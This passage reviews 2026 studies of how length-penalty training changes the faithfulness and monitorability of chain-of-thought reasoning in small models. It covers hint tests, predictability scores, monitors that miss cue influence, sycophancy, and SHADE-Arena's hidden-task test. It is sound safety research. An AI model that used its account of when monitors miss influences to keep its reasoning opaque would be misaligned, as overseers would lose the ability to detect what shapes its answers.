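In the two models the researchers trained themselves, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, the stricter score rose with the penalty coefficient and the number of training steps. It also rose roughly linearly with compression, which they measured as the reduction in median reasoning length on MATH500. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because an empty chain of thought can't contain an acknowledgement. The researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length and had trouble shortening it further without damaging the model.

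Part of the gain in faithfulness may arise because short chains of thought were more faithful all along and training made them more common. The researchers tested this by grouping the responses by length. Suppose the original model relies openly on the hint in 40% of its short chains and 20% of its long ones, and half of its chains are short. Its faithfulness score is then 30%. If training only raised the share of short chains to 80%, the score would be 36%. If the trained model actually scores 45%, length explains 6 of the 15 points gained, and the other 9, or 60%, need another explanation. In the real data, length left 59% of the gain unexplained for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B.

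Afterwards, the researchers also showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They then asked the reverse question so that a habit of answering "yes" would cancel out. When its reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to answer that the hint had been significant. This was still true when the penalised model was shown reasoning written by the original model, so the difference doesn't come only from how the reasoning is written.

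It is unclear why a penalty on correct mathematics solutions should have this effect. The researchers checked whether backtracking was involved, measuring it by how often the model wrote "wait". Backtracking became less frequent in mathematics as training went on, but among responses that followed a hint, it was about as frequent with the penalty as without it. At a given length, reasoning with more backtracking also tended to be more faithful, so a loss of backtracking is unlikely to have caused the rise.

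In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with length penalties. Their reasoning became much shorter, and they kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Misleading hints swayed their answers about as much as before, but a monitor reading the reasoning attributed fewer answers to the hints.

The conflict between the two studies looks real. Both asked whether the reasoning shows that a hint shaped the answer, and both included Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The difference might come from the penalties, the hints or the instructions to the judge. The forum researchers published the model responses with the judge's verdicts, so someone could run another judge on the same text and see whether the rise remains.

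### Predicting what a model will do

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness without hints, by testing whether a model's reasoning helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. In one task, the model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether she has diabetes. Another model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, then guesses what the first model will answer for a similar patient, once without the first model's reasoning and once with it.

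The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Olmo3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The reasoning added 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, for a score of 38.4%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained each of three models on competition mathematics with three kinds of length control: ThinkPrune's fixed limit, L1's target in the prompt, and the Kimi k1.5 score for relative length. They tested each L1 model at three targets, which makes 15 settings. The table gives the faithfulness score, in percent, averaged over seven tasks. Six tasks involve predicting something about a person, such as income or heart disease, and the seventh involves choosing which group a self-driving car should spare.

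| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Kimi k1.5 length score | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

The faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The clearest exception is Qwen3-8B trained with the Kimi reward, whose reasoning became 65% shorter while its faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The margins of error overlap, so the true gain may be small, but there is no sign of a loss. The same reward made Qwen3-4B's reasoning 75% shorter and lowered its faithfulness by almost 10 points. Neither the method nor the amount of compression is enough to predict the effect on faithfulness.

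### Less consistent answers

The losses occurred mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and defined consistency as the share that matched the most common one. If a model answers "yes" to the same question in only six of ten attempts, even a perfect observer can predict a single answer only 60% of the time.

Small changes in consistency have a large effect on the highest possible score. Suppose the predictor is right 65% of the time without the reasoning. If the model is 92% consistent, the highest possible score is (92 − 65) / (100 − 65), or 77%. At 83% consistency, the highest possible score is 51%.

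Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Qwen3-8B with the Kimi score used about 350 tokens of reasoning and became slightly more predictable. Olmo3-7B with an L1 target of 3,000 used nearly three times as many tokens, and its score fell by 18 points.

The figure of 0.87 somewhat overstates the link between consistency and the score, because consistency sets a ceiling on the score, which makes some correlation unavoidable. More informatively, Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated how much of each loss came from the lower ceiling, assuming that the reasoning stayed as useful relative to that ceiling as before. The ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. For Qwen3-4B at L1's two lower targets, it accounted for only about a quarter, so most of the loss there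 came from the reasoning becoming less informative.

The diabetes task is an example of this inconsistency. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and glucose was the deciding factor in its stated reasoning. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for normal ones. Glucose was still the main risk in its stated reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

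Results improved on other tasks. L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency on a bank-marketing task from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness score rose by around 20 points. An average over seven tasks can therefore hide large changes in both directions.

The reasoning was least helpful when the model gave different answers to the two similar cases. Even before length training, it lowered the predictors' accuracy on these cases by 2 to 3 points. In one example, Olmo3-7B's reasoning dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and treated glucose as decisive, but the model changed its answer for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk. After length training, the reasoning lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. An explanation would be most useful when the answers differ, because these cases show which detail changes the decision.

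L1's results may be due more to how well the training worked than to brevity. With a target of 512 tokens, the three models scored 68% or 69% on MATH500, compared with 89% to 92% before training. Olmo3-7B hardly followed its targets. When asked for 3,000 tokens on MATH500, it wrote about 1,400 and got 67% right. A model that has become worse at solving problems will probably also answer less consistently, whatever the length of its reasoning.

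But this can't account for every loss. With the Kimi score, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 90% while its faithfulness fell by almost 10 points, so checking only mathematics accuracy would not have revealed the drop.

The fall in this score is consistent with the forum post's finding that faithfulness rose. The hint test measures whether a model admits to one known influence on its answer, while the prediction test measures whether its reasoning helps predict its other answers. A model could acknowledge the professor's influence every time and still be inconsistent about which patients it considers diabetic.

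### Can a reader spot the influence?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, with a score that *Monitoring Monitorability* had introduced. They add a cue that favours a particular answer, and a monitor model reads the chain of thought and decides whether the cue influenced the result. The score is

detection rate × √(true negative rate without the cue × true negative rate with it)

A true negative is a response that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Multiplying the rates gives a score of zero to a monitor that flags everything or nothing.

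The detection rate needs adjusting because nobody can tell whether a particular answer would have been the same without the cue. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20% of attempts without the cue and 50% with it. At least 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%, are due to the cue. If the monitor flags 45% of the B answers, its adjusted detection rate is 45/60, or 75%. With true negative rates of 90% in both conditions, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

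Monitorability fell little, if at all, in a test of sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user. The models helped users make decisions and had information about the users' views, either from a short profile or from material such as emails and browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some chains of thought were 70% shorter. This may be because acknowledging a user's views takes only a sentence, which fits even in a shorter chain of thought. The trained models weren't more sycophantic. The effect of the user's views on their answers changed by less than 0.03 in 22 of 26 comparisons and became smaller in the other four.

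Results were worse on medical questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took 150 exam questions and added a cue to each, a sentence saying either that most colleagues believed a wrong option or that doctors most frequently diagnosed it. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but with L1's lowest target it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, it dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. On Qwen3-8B, in 40% of the answers that matched the cue, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring it, up from 6% before training.

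The size of the drop depended more on how much the reasoning had been shortened relative to the original model's (a correlation of 0.68) than on its absolute length. Olmo3-7B at L1's lowest target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A fixed minimum number of tokens would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Compression may not be the only cause of the large drops in monitorability. The versions with those drops had also lost 20 points or more on MATH500, and the Kimi score shortened reasoning heavily without reducing monitorability as much. Separating the effect of compression from that of lost accuracy would require a model that is equally brief but still accurate.

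Some models also became easier to mislead, which the monitorability score doesn't measure. Telling Olmo3-7B that doctors most often diagnose a wrong option raised the probability of that answer by 0.25 before training and by 0.39 after training with the Kimi score. Qwen3-4B also became more susceptible to the medical cues in every setting, though often only slightly. A reader might notice these influences as easily as before but face more of them.

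### Monitorability after training with longer limits

If brevity in itself made reasoning harder to monitor, a model trained with more room to write should be easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found the reverse. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same mathematics problems with three maximum response lengths, then measured monitorability on four kinds of question with misleading hints and essentially the same score:

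| Limit in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

All three versions could write up to 8,192 tokens in the test, so the differences come from training. Longer training limits gave slightly better accuracy but lower monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer responses during training encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

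A tight limit also puts pressure on length, but it isn't the same as a penalty, so this result is in tension with Little's without directly contradicting it. The effect was modest and was measured in one small model. Changing the difficulty of the training problems made a bigger difference, with an average of 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones.

Xiong and colleagues' wider results may be linked to the findings on consistency. Across their training runs, models usually became more monitorable as their next-token choices became more predictable. The relationship was especially strong on a set of medical questions, where the correlation between randomness and monitorability was −0.82 for the 1.5B model. Perhaps a length control does little harm unless it makes the model's reasoning erratic. None of these studies tested that idea directly, and predictable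 tokens don't guarantee consistent answers.

Scores based on hints may also mislead. In Xiong and colleagues' models, higher monitorability was associated with more attention to the prompt and, often, less attention from the answer to the reasoning, where attention measures how much weight the network gives to earlier text. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that follows its prompt closely may mention the hint more often even if its reasoning has little to do with how it reaches the answer.

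Studies of other penalties also disagree. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from penalizing word count. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length.

### Small models and short tasks

The largest model with a specified size in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have between 1.5 and 8 billion. The side effects might be stronger or weaker in larger models. Larger models can often answer questions with less written reasoning, which could make it easier to leave out something that influenced the answer, but they may also lose less accuracy and consistency when developers shorten their reasoning.

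Both the forum researchers and Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, and they updated small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, instead of the whole model. A commercial model is also trained on many other tasks, some of which could teach it to copy code in full or explain its refusals. With more tasks, the length penalty can also change more kinds of behaviour.

None of the faithfulness or monitorability tests covered agents that work through long tasks with tools. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a monitor can catch an agent pursuing a hidden task alongside its assigned one. In preliminary trials, even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the assigned tasks reliably enough for the test to be useful.
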